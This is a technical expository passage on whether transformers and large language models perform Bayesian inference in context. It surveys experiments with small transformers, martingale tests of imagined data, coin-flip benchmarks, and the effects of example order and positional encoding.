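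A prompt makes the inference harder because it strings together unrelated examples, and the jumps between them would be improbable in a real document. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed if the examples provide enough information about the concept to outweigh those misleading jumps. Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that this guarantee is asymptotic. It applies as the number of examples keeps growing, so it doesn't establish what happens with five.

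In a 2022 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár connected this paper to exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem. Text is not exchangeable, but a mixture of hidden Markov models still includes the latent quantity without requiring exchangeability.

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022), Samuel Müller and colleagues turned the log-loss argument into a practical method, prior-data fitted networks. Someone writes down a prior, simulates many datasets from it, and trains a transformer to predict held-out labels from the rest of each dataset. Given a real dataset in its prompt, the trained network approximates the posterior predictive in a single pass, without separately computing a posterior. The prior is explicit, unlike a language model's, because a person wrote the simulator.

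### Small transformers and exact answers

Researchers can use the same recipe to check a network against a reference Bayesian model. In Agarwal and colleagues' first task, each sequence is based on a hidden random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves, and the prompt reveals the mapping one pair at a time. The exact forecast gives equal probability to every symbol that has not yet appeared as an output. After three pairs, each of the 17 remaining symbols has probability 1/17, and the entropy is 4.09 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the network can't succeed by memorizing them.

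A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the exact entropy to within 0.003 bits, on average, over 2,000 mappings it had never seen. (The same paper's comparison of architectures gives 0.007 bits.) A feed-forward network of about the same size, which has no attention mechanism for relating one part of the prompt to another, was off by 1.85 bits. A forecast spread evenly over the wrong 17 symbols would also have the right entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found a KL divergence of about 0.0012 bits for new inputs.

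Their other results are more mixed. In one task, the network had to track the state of a hidden Markov model whose parameters appeared at the start of the prompt. The entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50, nearly 400 times the error at 20 steps. The error at 50 steps is still small, but predictive resampling needs long runs, so errors that grow with length are a problem.

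In a linear regression with three unknown coefficients, the KL divergence from the exact forecast was 0.049 bits. For the coin, ignoring an imagined flip adds only 0.0042 bits to the loss on the next flip, though the two tasks are not directly comparable. A network can therefore be close to Bayesian by the usual standards and still have errors larger than the signal that an uncertainty estimate relies on.

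Feder and Urbanke checked whether networks learn the prior itself. They trained one small transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 flips, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between exact Bayesian forecasters with the same two priors is 2.290 bits, and both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

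They also built sources with hidden structure. In one, each of sixteen labels encodes a pair of values, say one of two colours and one of eight numbers. The colour depends only on the previous colour and the number only on the previous number, and the code changes with every sequence. The values below are the extra loss per label after 1,024 labels, compared with a forecaster who knows all the parameters.

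| Forecaster | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian, knows that some code exists | 0.038 |
| Exact Bayesian, treats the labels as unrelated | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers, trained for longer (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The two-layer transformers predicted no better than a forecaster who ignores the structure, while the larger ones learned almost all of it. The larger ones also had more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from depth.

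Perhaps the best evidence is that the networks reproduce Bayesian mistakes. In another experiment, Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on pairs with a fixed code and scrambled the labels at test time. A Bayesian forecaster that keeps its original assumptions can never fully recover from this. They calculated from those assumptions alone that its permanent extra loss would be 2.237 bits per label. After 1,024 labels, the exact Bayesian forecaster's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. A network that had learned a more flexible rule of thumb would probably have adapted at least partly.

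### Priors in the prompt, and prompts outside the training data

The prior is ordinarily fixed in the weights once training ends. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* shows how to supply it in the prompt instead. The paper trains a transformer on prompts that begin with 20 additional datasets of 50 examples each. The tasks behind these datasets share a prior with the task of interest, so the network can infer the prior from them.

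In linear regression, the transformer's forecasts closely matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian model, which explicitly calculates the prior from the same datasets. The researchers then kept five target examples fixed in a classification task and changed only the preceding datasets. The forecasts shifted roughly as they should under a new prior. They were much further from the forecasts produced by pooling all the examples as if they came from one task.

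The benefit depends on the prompts resembling the training data. On real temperature records, two additional datasets improved the average log loss from −2.02 to −2.33 when the training data covered the whole year (log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). When the network trained on the first half of 2019 and predicted the second half, the additional datasets worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13.

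The log-loss argument does not constrain a network's predictions on prompts that never occur in training, so those predictions depend entirely on how the network generalizes. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied such a case with 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each. The training data consist of groups of three symbols in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. Suppose each effect matches its cause 80% of the time and both values of the cause are equally common. One observed effect then makes the matching cause 80% likely, and two agreeing effects make it 94% likely.

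Each network trained on three such systems with different strengths, but in one of them it never had to predict the cause from both effects. When tested on that prediction, the networks still combined the two effects roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though they increased their confidence too little when the effects agreed. Their KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times larger than on the data as a whole. They also treated the two effects as interchangeable, to within their general prediction error.

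### Some optimal forecasts are hard to learn

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made both the rule and the kind of rule uncertain. With 16 symbols arranged in a circle, half of the sequences use a rotation, which moves every symbol the same number of places, and the rest use a random one-to-one mapping. The first pair always fits some rotation. If the mapping is random, the second pair agrees with that rotation with probability 1/15, so agreement makes a rotation 15 times more likely than a random mapping. A third agreeing pair raises the odds to 210 to 1. A Bayesian forecaster therefore quickly favours the simpler rule, without an explicit preference for simplicity.

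The researchers trained transformers with 2.8 million parameters on several versions of this problem. In some, the symbols were integers with the same meaning in every sequence. In others, each sequence had its own random relabelling, and for rotations the start of the prompt gave the new order. The table lists the average entropy error in bits.

| Special rule, as opposed to a random mapping | Fixed meanings | New labels each time |
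|---|---|---|
| Swaps: if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rotation: add a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Scaling: multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Affine map: multiply, then add | 1.11 | — |

The posterior predictive minimizes the log loss in all of these cases, but the networks learned it in only some. Recognizing a swap requires finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol, which attention does easily. A relabelled rotation requires decoding the labels and then doing arithmetic with them. A network that only had to decode the labels reached 100% accuracy, while one that also had to add reached 18.6%.

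Network size doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Increasing it from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters reduced the error on relabelled rotations only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. For affine maps, a network with 25 million parameters did no better than the original. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning on ordinary rotations, so a network may be able to learn affine maps with a better procedure. But their results show that a large network trained on the right loss doesn't automatically become Bayesian.

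### Which prior does a trained network use?

The derivation takes π to be the distribution of the training tasks, but a real training set contains only finitely many tasks. This leaves open whether the prior should cover only those tasks or the wider population they came from.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways a transformer could make its predictions. Each task was a linear regression with its own coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution, and the researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training set. To minimize the training loss, a network should learn those tasks and infer which one generated the prompt. The alternative is ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated coefficients towards zero. It gives the Bayesian prediction when the coefficients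 could be any draw from that normal distribution.

When trained on few tasks, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian who knows the list of training tasks, and they failed on new ones. Above a certain number of training tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and did well on new tasks. Feder and Urbanke cite this result to warn that a good average loss doesn't establish Bayesian behaviour.

In the title, "non-Bayesian" means that the predictions don't match those of a Bayesian whose prior is the list of training tasks. Above the threshold, the transformers no longer match the forecaster with the lowest possible loss on their own training distribution, which contradicts a simple reading of the log-loss argument. But they come close to the Bayesian predictor for a different and more useful prior. This is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that training tasks determine the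 prior than against the claim that the forecasts are coherent under some prior.

The longer a list of possible coin biases is, the less a network gains from learning it. If the only biases are 0.2 and 0.8, knowing this changes the forecast after seven heads in ten flips from 0.667 to 0.798. If there are a hundred biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring ones differ by about 0.01, and for a nearly fair coin it takes about 2,500 flips before the standard error of the observed frequency is that small. On short prompts, a network would therefore gain almost nothing from memorizing the hundred biases.

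The network's design may matter too. Feder and Urbanke treat an untrained architecture as a prior over forecasting rules, under which some rules take more training sequences to learn than others. If a smooth rule like ridge regression is easier to learn than a table of thousands of tasks, that could explain the threshold.

The multi-task transformer departed from its training prior in a similar way. When the test prior lay outside the training range and there were few target examples, its forecasts were closer to the correct ones than those of the hierarchical Bayesian model, which was restricted to that range. The researchers conjecture that the network can extrapolate to new priors.

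Such departures can help with prediction, but they make it unclear what an uncertainty estimate means. After seven heads in ten flips, the epistemic variance is 0.0171 under a uniform prior on the coin's bias, but only 0.0014 if the bias must be 0.2 or 0.8. Both values are correct Bayesian answers, each for its own prior.

### The Bayes gap

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, ask how quickly a network approaches the Bayesian predictor as its training set grows. They work with squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the noise-free answer and $M(P)$ the model's prediction from a prompt $P$. For any prompt,

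$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-M(P))^2 \mid P\big] = \underbrace{\big(M(P)-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid P]\big)^2}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid P)}_{\text{posterior variance}},$$

and averaging over prompts gives the total risk. For the coin, a model that forecasts the raw frequency of 0.7 has a Bayes gap of (0.7 − 2/3)², or 0.0011. The posterior variance is the familiar 0.0171, so most of the error comes from having seen only ten flips. Better training can reduce only the gap. The posterior variance falls, on average, as the prompt gets longer.

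This decomposition holds for any predictor, including a terrible one, so it is no evidence that a model is Bayesian. The substantive result is a bound on the gap. With $N$ training prompts of $p$ examples each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected gap is at most of order

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of features the network computes from each example, $d$ is the dimension of an example, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the data. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data to train. The last term depends only on the number of prompts, so in this bound longer prompts can't fully make up for training on too few tasks.

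The training mixture may contain several families of tasks, such as linear and nonlinear regressions. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, if the families are distinguishable enough, the error from not knowing which one applies shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In their simulations, about three examples were often enough. They also show that when the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, the Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the size of the shift.

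The proof of the main bound covers only a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight and averages their features, so the order of the examples can't affect its forecasts. Standard transformers weight examples by content, and most also receive position information, which is one way order can influence their forecasts. In experiments with a standard architecture modelled on GPT-2, the gap still generally shrank as $N$ and $p$ grew. A formula combining $N$ and $p$ explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for $N$ alone and 2% for $p$ alone.

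Having no Bayes gap under squared error also guarantees only that a prediction has the right mean, but predictive resampling uses the whole forecast distribution. A model could have the right mean for every prompt that occurs in training and still generate futures with far too much or too little spread.

### From simulated tasks to text

These experiments show that transformers can approximate Bayesian prediction very closely when they train on suitable data. Nearly all used sequences from a simulator with a known prior, and nobody knows the corresponding distribution for text. Feder and Urbanke expect this approximation to fail unless the training data are fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because otherwise there is no well-defined Bayesian predictor for the network to approach. Web text fits this condition poorly because it repeats some passages many times and changes over the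 years.

Prompts are also a problem because a list of labelled restaurant reviews, for example, is a rare kind of document, so errors on it contribute little to the training loss. When text does contain lists of examples, their order may carry information, as in a textbook that moves from easy cases to hard ones. A model that learned to use this order would predict the textbook better but would violate exchangeability on a shuffled prompt. Chat models are also trained further with human feedback or other rewards, and this training no longer aims to minimize log loss on text.

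Dalal and colleagues tried their swap task on several commercial language models, all of them now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest entropy error, at 0.55 bits, followed by GPT-4o at 0.60, but GPT-4o was the best at judging whether the mapping consisted of swaps. The transformer trained for the task had an error of 0.011 bits. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had only the five most likely tokens for some models and twenty samples per prompt for others. Still, the commercial models generally became more confident as evidence accumulated, and their implied probability of a swap rule moved in the right direction.

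The prompt in this comparison stated that the mapping was one-to-one, but not that half of the mappings would consist of swaps. A perfect Bayesian who considered swaps unlikely at first would also have missed the reference answer. Researchers don't know a language model's prior, so to find out whether the model is coherent under that prior, they need tests that work without knowing it, such as checking whether the model's forecasts have the martingale property.

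## Do large language models pass the tests that a Bayesian predictor must pass?

Falck and colleagues built such tests around the headache-drug trial. Half of the trial's 100 patients take the new drug and half take ibuprofen, and the outcome is whether a patient is free of symptoms four hours later. After 50 patients, the company must decide whether to stop early. It has a language model simulate the other 50 patients many times, and continues the trial if the new drug's advantage, averaged over these simulations, is above a threshold.

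Imagining patients should not, on average, change the model's forecast for any given patient, and it should not matter whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first. If the forecast changes anyway, the company's decision depends on how many patients the model imagined and in what order. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its predictions just by querying itself. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies their result to research that uses language models in place of survey respondents.

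### Three tests on imagined data

Nobody can check the martingale property for every prompt and every future step, so Falck and colleagues tested a few consequences of it. In each test, they gave a model $n$ simulated observations and had it generate a path of $m$ more. They usually generated 200 paths.

The **drift test** checks that the expected value stays the same along the path. It subtracts the average of the second half of each path from the average of the first half:

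$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Big(g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\big)-g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\big)\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the number of paths and $z^{(j)}_{n+i}$ is the $i$-th imagined value on path $j$. For coins, $g(z) = z$. For continuous data, the researchers also tried $g(z) = z^2$, which can reveal a change in spread. For a Bayesian predictor, the expected result is zero.

A model can keep the right average at every step and still produce a faulty pattern. Suppose heads has probability 1/2 overall, but 0.4 just after a head and 0.6 just after a tail. The drift test would find nothing wrong. But after a head, the chance of heads is 0.4 on the next flip and 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 on the flip after that. The martingale property requires these two chances to be equal, because past values must not predict the direction of later changes. The **correlation test** therefore checks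 that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z_{i+k}-Z_{i+1})\,Z_i \mid z_{1:n}\big]=0$$

for imagined values $Z_i$. In this example, with $k=2$, the left-hand side is 1/2 × (0.52 − 0.4) = 0.06.

The **spread test** concerns epistemic uncertainty. It estimates the parameter from each imagined path alone (for a coin, the share of heads) and measures the spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these estimates. If $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, a Bayesian model's spread should shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many real flips should halve it.

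The researchers used $m=n/2$ here. With paths this short, only about a third of the variance comes from uncertainty about the coin, and the rest is sampling noise. A forecaster that ignored the imagined flips and repeated its original forecast would pass the drift and correlation tests. The spread of its paths would shrink at the right rate but be about 18% too small, so the size of the spread matters as well as the rate.

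### Where the confidence bands come from

With only 200 random paths, even a perfect Bayesian would not score exactly zero on the first two tests. Falck and colleagues estimated the expected variation by running the same procedure 300 times with a reference Bayesian model and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. For coins, the reference model had a uniform prior.

A language model's own prior is unknown, but this hardly affects the bands. Suppose 25 of 50 flips were heads. A uniform prior gives a forecast of 26/52, or 0.50, for heads on the next flip. A Beta(1,11) prior, which gives most weight to low probabilities of heads, gives 26/62, or 0.42. But Falck and colleagues found that the bands for these two priors differed by only about 0.0001 in one of their coin experiments. The difference is small because the drift and correlation tests measure changes along a path, and these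 changes average zero under either prior.

The spread test depends on the prior, but less so as data accumulate. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posteriors from all reasonable priors approach the same normal distribution. A prior that rules out the true value, for example, is not reasonable in this sense.

Two other choices make the tests easier to pass. The researchers discarded paths with unusual averages, and for the drift and correlation tests they shuffled the observed data before generating each path. Shuffling averages over orderings, which hides some of the effect that prompt order may have.

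### How the models of 2023 performed

The tested models were Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4. All are now several generations old. The prompt stated that the observations were independent. For coins and normal data, it also named the distribution and left only its parameter unknown.

| Data | Observed | Imagined | Result on the drift and correlation tests |
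|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the bands; GPT-4 is the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | Many more failures |
| Normal, mean −1, variance 1 | 100 | 50 | All models fail except GPT-3.5 (GPT-4 not tested) |
| Fever and diagnosis, as text | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fail |

GPT-4 failed on short sequences of coin flips when the bias was 0.3 or 0.5. Replacing the digits 0 and 1 with random words, such as animal names, made no important difference to the models' behaviour. In a longer experiment, Llama 2 and Mistral were given 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, and both drifted steadily towards 1. If 1 meant "free of symptoms", a drug would look more effective as the model generated more patients.

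For the normal data, GPT-3.5 passed both tests, but the values it generated varied too little. Their variance was 0.711, with a 95% interval from 0.680 to 0.742. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only add to that, so any Bayesian who accepted the prompt would generate values with a variance above 1. GPT-3.5's forecasts were therefore inconsistent with the stated problem, even if they were consistent with one another. With a true mean of 0 instead of −1, the models often appeared to pass on short paths.

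The text task describes patients with a novel disease. Half of them have a fever, and the disease is present in 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without. The researchers tested the two groups separately. (The appendix to the paper gives 100 observed and 50 imagined patients, instead of 80 and 40.)

The spread test covered only the fair coin with short paths, where all the models roughly satisfied the martingale property. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread shrank too slowly as the number of real flips grew. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. It is hard to find a prior that explains both of GPT-3.5's errors, because a prior strong enough to make a forecaster confident after a few flips should keep it confident after many. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral, which had also done best on the other coin tests, came closest to the Bayesian rate, though individual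 runs of GPT-3 deviated visibly from the reference.

### How much do the failures prove?

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They found several clear violations, and one is enough to refute the claim that it is exactly Bayesian. But Chlon and colleagues argue that a model can fail these tests with little increase in log loss. It is harder to tell whether the models are far enough from Bayesian for it to matter.

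If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues restricted most of their tests to short paths because such lapses accumulate. The harm also depends on how long a lapse lasts. A single odd flip hardly matters, but if the model printed only 1s after a lapse, the average chance of a 1 for a fair coin would rise from 0.5 to 0.82 by the hundredth flip. Long runs simulated with such a model would be useless, even though its predictions one step ahead would be nearly Bayesian.

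Long paths also make a constant flaw easier to detect. Suppose the chance of heads rises by 0.001 with every imagined flip. On a path of 25 flips, the two halves then differ by about 0.0125, well within the band of roughly ±0.028 for a fair coin. On a path of 100 flips, they differ by 0.05, and the band is only about ±0.014. So a model can pass on short paths and fail on long ones without its behaviour changing.

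Passing the test on short paths is therefore weak evidence that the model's uncertainty is usable. After 50 flips of a fair coin, the epistemic variance is about 0.0047. With 200 paths of 25 flips, chance alone can move the correlation statistic by about 0.01 in either direction, so an error as large as the whole epistemic variance could go unnoticed.

Another objection is that people rarely ask language models for random sequences. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) shows that models produce them badly even when the distribution is fully specified and there is nothing to infer. The study tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 draws from each of 15 such distributions. When a model gave all the draws in one response, the median pass rate on a statistical test was 7%. When each draw was requested separately, ten of the eleven models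 failed on every distribution.

One of the distributions was a coin with a 0.7 chance of a 1. In separate requests, eight of the eleven models missed this probability by 0.27 or more. In a single long response, none missed it by more than 0.16. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-correction, which presumably means that a model adds 0s after too many 1s. Such draws would be negatively correlated, like draws from an urn without replacement, whereas successive flips are independent for a Bayesian who knows the bias. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can sample fairly well if they use tools or work through the steps of a random-number algorithm.

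Bad sampling makes the failures harder to interpret, because a model might infer the coin's bias correctly and still write an unnatural sequence of flips. The failures matter for predictive resampling either way, since the method needs both good inference and good sampling. The fever task suggests that the failures also extend beyond coins and numbers, although its main results cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

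These two were also the only models in the study with instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, and they generally did worst. Falck and colleagues find the comparison between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3 especially suggestive because they consider the two similar apart from this training. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) also identifies training after the initial text-prediction stage as a key cause of poor randomness. It cites a finding by West and Potts that base models, which have not had this additional training, are better at generating random numbers. Because Falck and colleagues compared so few models, instruction tuning is a plausible but unproven cause of the worse results.

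Falck and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-3 further on the task itself, using 10,000 simulated coin sequences. It then followed the martingale property more closely, as one would expect from the log-loss argument, but still didn't pass every check.

### Better results for the next flip

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion, but they measured something different. They read the probability of heads on the next flip directly from the model's output and rescaled it so that heads and tails summed to 1. They generated no imagined paths, so their results show how models learn from real flips, but not whether forecasts for different steps are consistent with one another.

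Gupta and colleagues tested small open models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families on coin flips. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model how often the coin lands heads made little difference, and it usually still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing it example flips worked much better. As few as three flips improved the forecasts considerably, although even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the true bias. In a separate family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were no better at learning from the flips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors rather than faulty updating.

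To study the updating more closely, they used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared each model with a Bayesian forecaster that gradually forgets. It keeps a weight α for heads and β for tails, and updates them after every flip:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + \mathbf{1}[\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + \mathbf{1}[\text{tails}]$$

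The forecast for heads is α/(α+β). If γ is 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian rule for a coin. If γ is below 1, older flips count for less, and the total weight can't stay above 1/(1−γ) flips however long the prompt is. The table shows each model's best-fitting γ, with this limit in brackets.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
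| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2 flips) | — |
| OLMoE | 0.33 (1.5 flips) | — |

The models discount evidence heavily, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as making local Bayesian updates with a slight discount. Even in the model with the longest memory, the evidence carries the weight of about 11 flips. Instruction tuning shortened the memory of Llama and Gemma but lengthened that of Mistral.

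Some forgetting may be sensible, because the coin did change and a Bayesian who suspected this would also give more weight to recent flips. The fitted values might be higher for a coin with a constant bias. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) develops the same idea and attributes prediction errors mainly to the model's wrong assumptions about the data.

If language models do forget in this way, they can pass two of Falck and colleagues' tests, the drift and correlation tests, and still give terrible uncertainty estimates. The forgetful forecaster would pass both because the next flip leaves its forecast unchanged on average, which is the martingale property. But an ordinary Bayesian model gives each new flip less weight than the one before, while the forgetful forecaster eventually gives every new flip the same share of the weight, 1−γ. Its forecast therefore can't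 settle at an intermediate value, and every imagined run ends in all heads or all tails.

With Llama's γ of 0.88, each imagined flip gets 12% of the weight. After a long prompt, the variance of the forecast across runs would reach 76% of the total variance within 100 imagined flips. Predictive resampling would count that share as epistemic. For a coin of constant bias and a uniform prior, the correct share after 100 real flips is about 1%. The spread test could detect this problem because the spread would not shrink as the prompt got longer.

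### Newer models

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coin flips. Each conversation contained 100 flips, delivered one per turn, and the researchers compared each model's probability of heads with the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 1/2. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their forecasts were often too extreme, close to 0 or 1 for coins whose true bias was 0.25 or 0.75. Showing all the flips in a single prompt noticeably changed the smaller models' forecasts.

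Like Gupta and colleagues, Samanta and colleagues tested only forecasts of the next flip. A model that makes extreme forecasts may still be coherent, because someone who thought most coins were heavily biased would make them too. But a Bayesian who knows how the flips arise should give the same forecast for the same flips in either format, so the smaller models' sensitivity to format is harder to explain with a prior.

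In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the closest repetition of the martingale tests on newer language models. They consider random-number generation too artificial, so they instead had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. They found that the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

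Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, adapted the tests for small transformers trained to play bandit games. In theory, a perfectly trained network should choose options as Thompson sampling does. They had the networks simulate future choices and payoffs, and checked whether the probability of choosing each option stayed the same on average.

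One network learned to predict the next choice and payoff from records of Thompson sampling. It failed the martingale test in all but two settings, even though its total losses in one of the games were close to those of Thompson sampling. Another network, which learned to predict the payoff of the best option, failed in every setting. Its results are harder to interpret because the best option has a higher payoff, on average, than one chosen under uncertainty, so the network might generate payoffs that are too high even if its training were perfect.

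Chen and colleagues report p-values, which don't directly measure the size of the violations, but we can estimate the size because each test used 5,000 runs. In many settings the p-value is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which implies that some combination of the choice probabilities shifted on average by more than half the standard deviation across runs. An uncertainty estimate with that much bias would be badly off-centre. In several settings with win-or-lose payoffs, the network trained on Thompson sampling had p-values of around 0.02, which correspond to a shift of only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Both results count as failures at the usual 5% level, but only the larger shift would make much practical difference.

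The researchers also built networks designed to ignore the order of past choices and payoffs, so reordering the history did not change their forecasts. These networks still failed every martingale test. Their forecasts also changed when the researchers replaced the individual payoffs with others that had nearly the same average for each option. This replacement should make no difference to a Bayesian who knows that payoffs are normally distributed and knows their variance.

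## Why does the order of the examples matter, and what does it cost?

The bandit networks were specially designed to ignore order. A standard language model processes its prompt as a sequence, and its positional encodings and causal mask let the order of the examples affect its forecasts.

### How order gets into a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, and attention lets a token collect information from other tokens. It gives token $j$ a score $z_j$ for its relevance to the current token and outputs a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ computed from the tokens:

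$$\text{output} = \sum_j \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}\, v_j$$

If the scores and vectors depend only on what the tokens are, shuffling the tokens only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output stays the same. For coin flips with equal scores, the output would reflect the share of heads but not the order of the flips.

Such a network couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", or work out which label belongs to which restaurant review, so designers add positional encodings. Some encodings add a position-dependent vector to each token. Others change the attention scores. ALiBi subtracts an amount proportional to the distance between two tokens, so a penalty of 1/16 per token multiplies the factor $e^{z_j}$ of a token 16 places back by 0.37. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to position, so the score depends on how far apart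 the tokens are. The positional information that links a label to its review also distinguishes the first review from the fourth.

The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones, because the model has to predict them. This makes the model sensitive to token order even without positional encoding. Suppose the prompt is three coin flips and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each flip contributes to the output at the third token.

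| Attention layers | First flip | Second flip | Third flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

With one layer, all flips count equally. With two layers, earlier flips count more, because the first flip reaches the third token both directly and through the second token. The weighted share of heads is therefore 0.61 for heads, tails, tails but only 0.11 for tails, tails, heads.

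*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, even when the attention weights depend on content. The proof covers networks made only of attention layers. Real transformers also carry each token's own vector forward, which should slow this concentration. Distance-based encodings such as ALiBi favour nearby tokens within each layer, which counteracts the causal mask's bias toward the first token. A language model may therefore give too much weight to the start of a prompt or to its end, depending on which effect is stronger.

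Removing the positional encodings would not make a language model ignore order. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with and without them. Perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the log loss in bits per token, was 13.10 without encodings and 13.05 with learned ones. A small separate network could predict each token's position from the middle layers about equally well in both models. Shuffling the tokens before a word raised the average loss on that word from about 4 to 11 in the model without encodings, so that model was using their order.

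The same change raised the perplexity of a model with no causal mask from about 4 to 147, which supports the idea that the mask supplies the missing information about position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that position can be recovered even from a causal transformer with random, untrained weights.

### From near chance to near the best

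Soon after in-context learning was discovered, researchers noticed that the order of the examples affects accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested four labelled examples in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on a sentiment task and others about 50%, which is chance. Good orders didn't transfer between models. One that gave 88.7% with a GPT-2 model gave 51.6% with a smaller version. Adding examples improved accuracy, but much of the variation between orders remained.

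Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the examples. The model tended to repeat labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative.

But accuracy can exaggerate the effect of order. With one prompt, the model gave most sentences a probability above 0.5 of being positive, but it still generally ranked positive sentences above negative ones. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. If many probabilities lie near the cutoff, a reordering that shifts them all slightly can change most of the answers.

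Typical effects seem to be smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they randomly reordered the same examples, and 2.3 points when they replaced the examples but kept the rule for ordering them fixed. Reordering the examples mattered nearly as much as replacing them, even though different examples are different evidence and would change even a Bayesian's forecasts.

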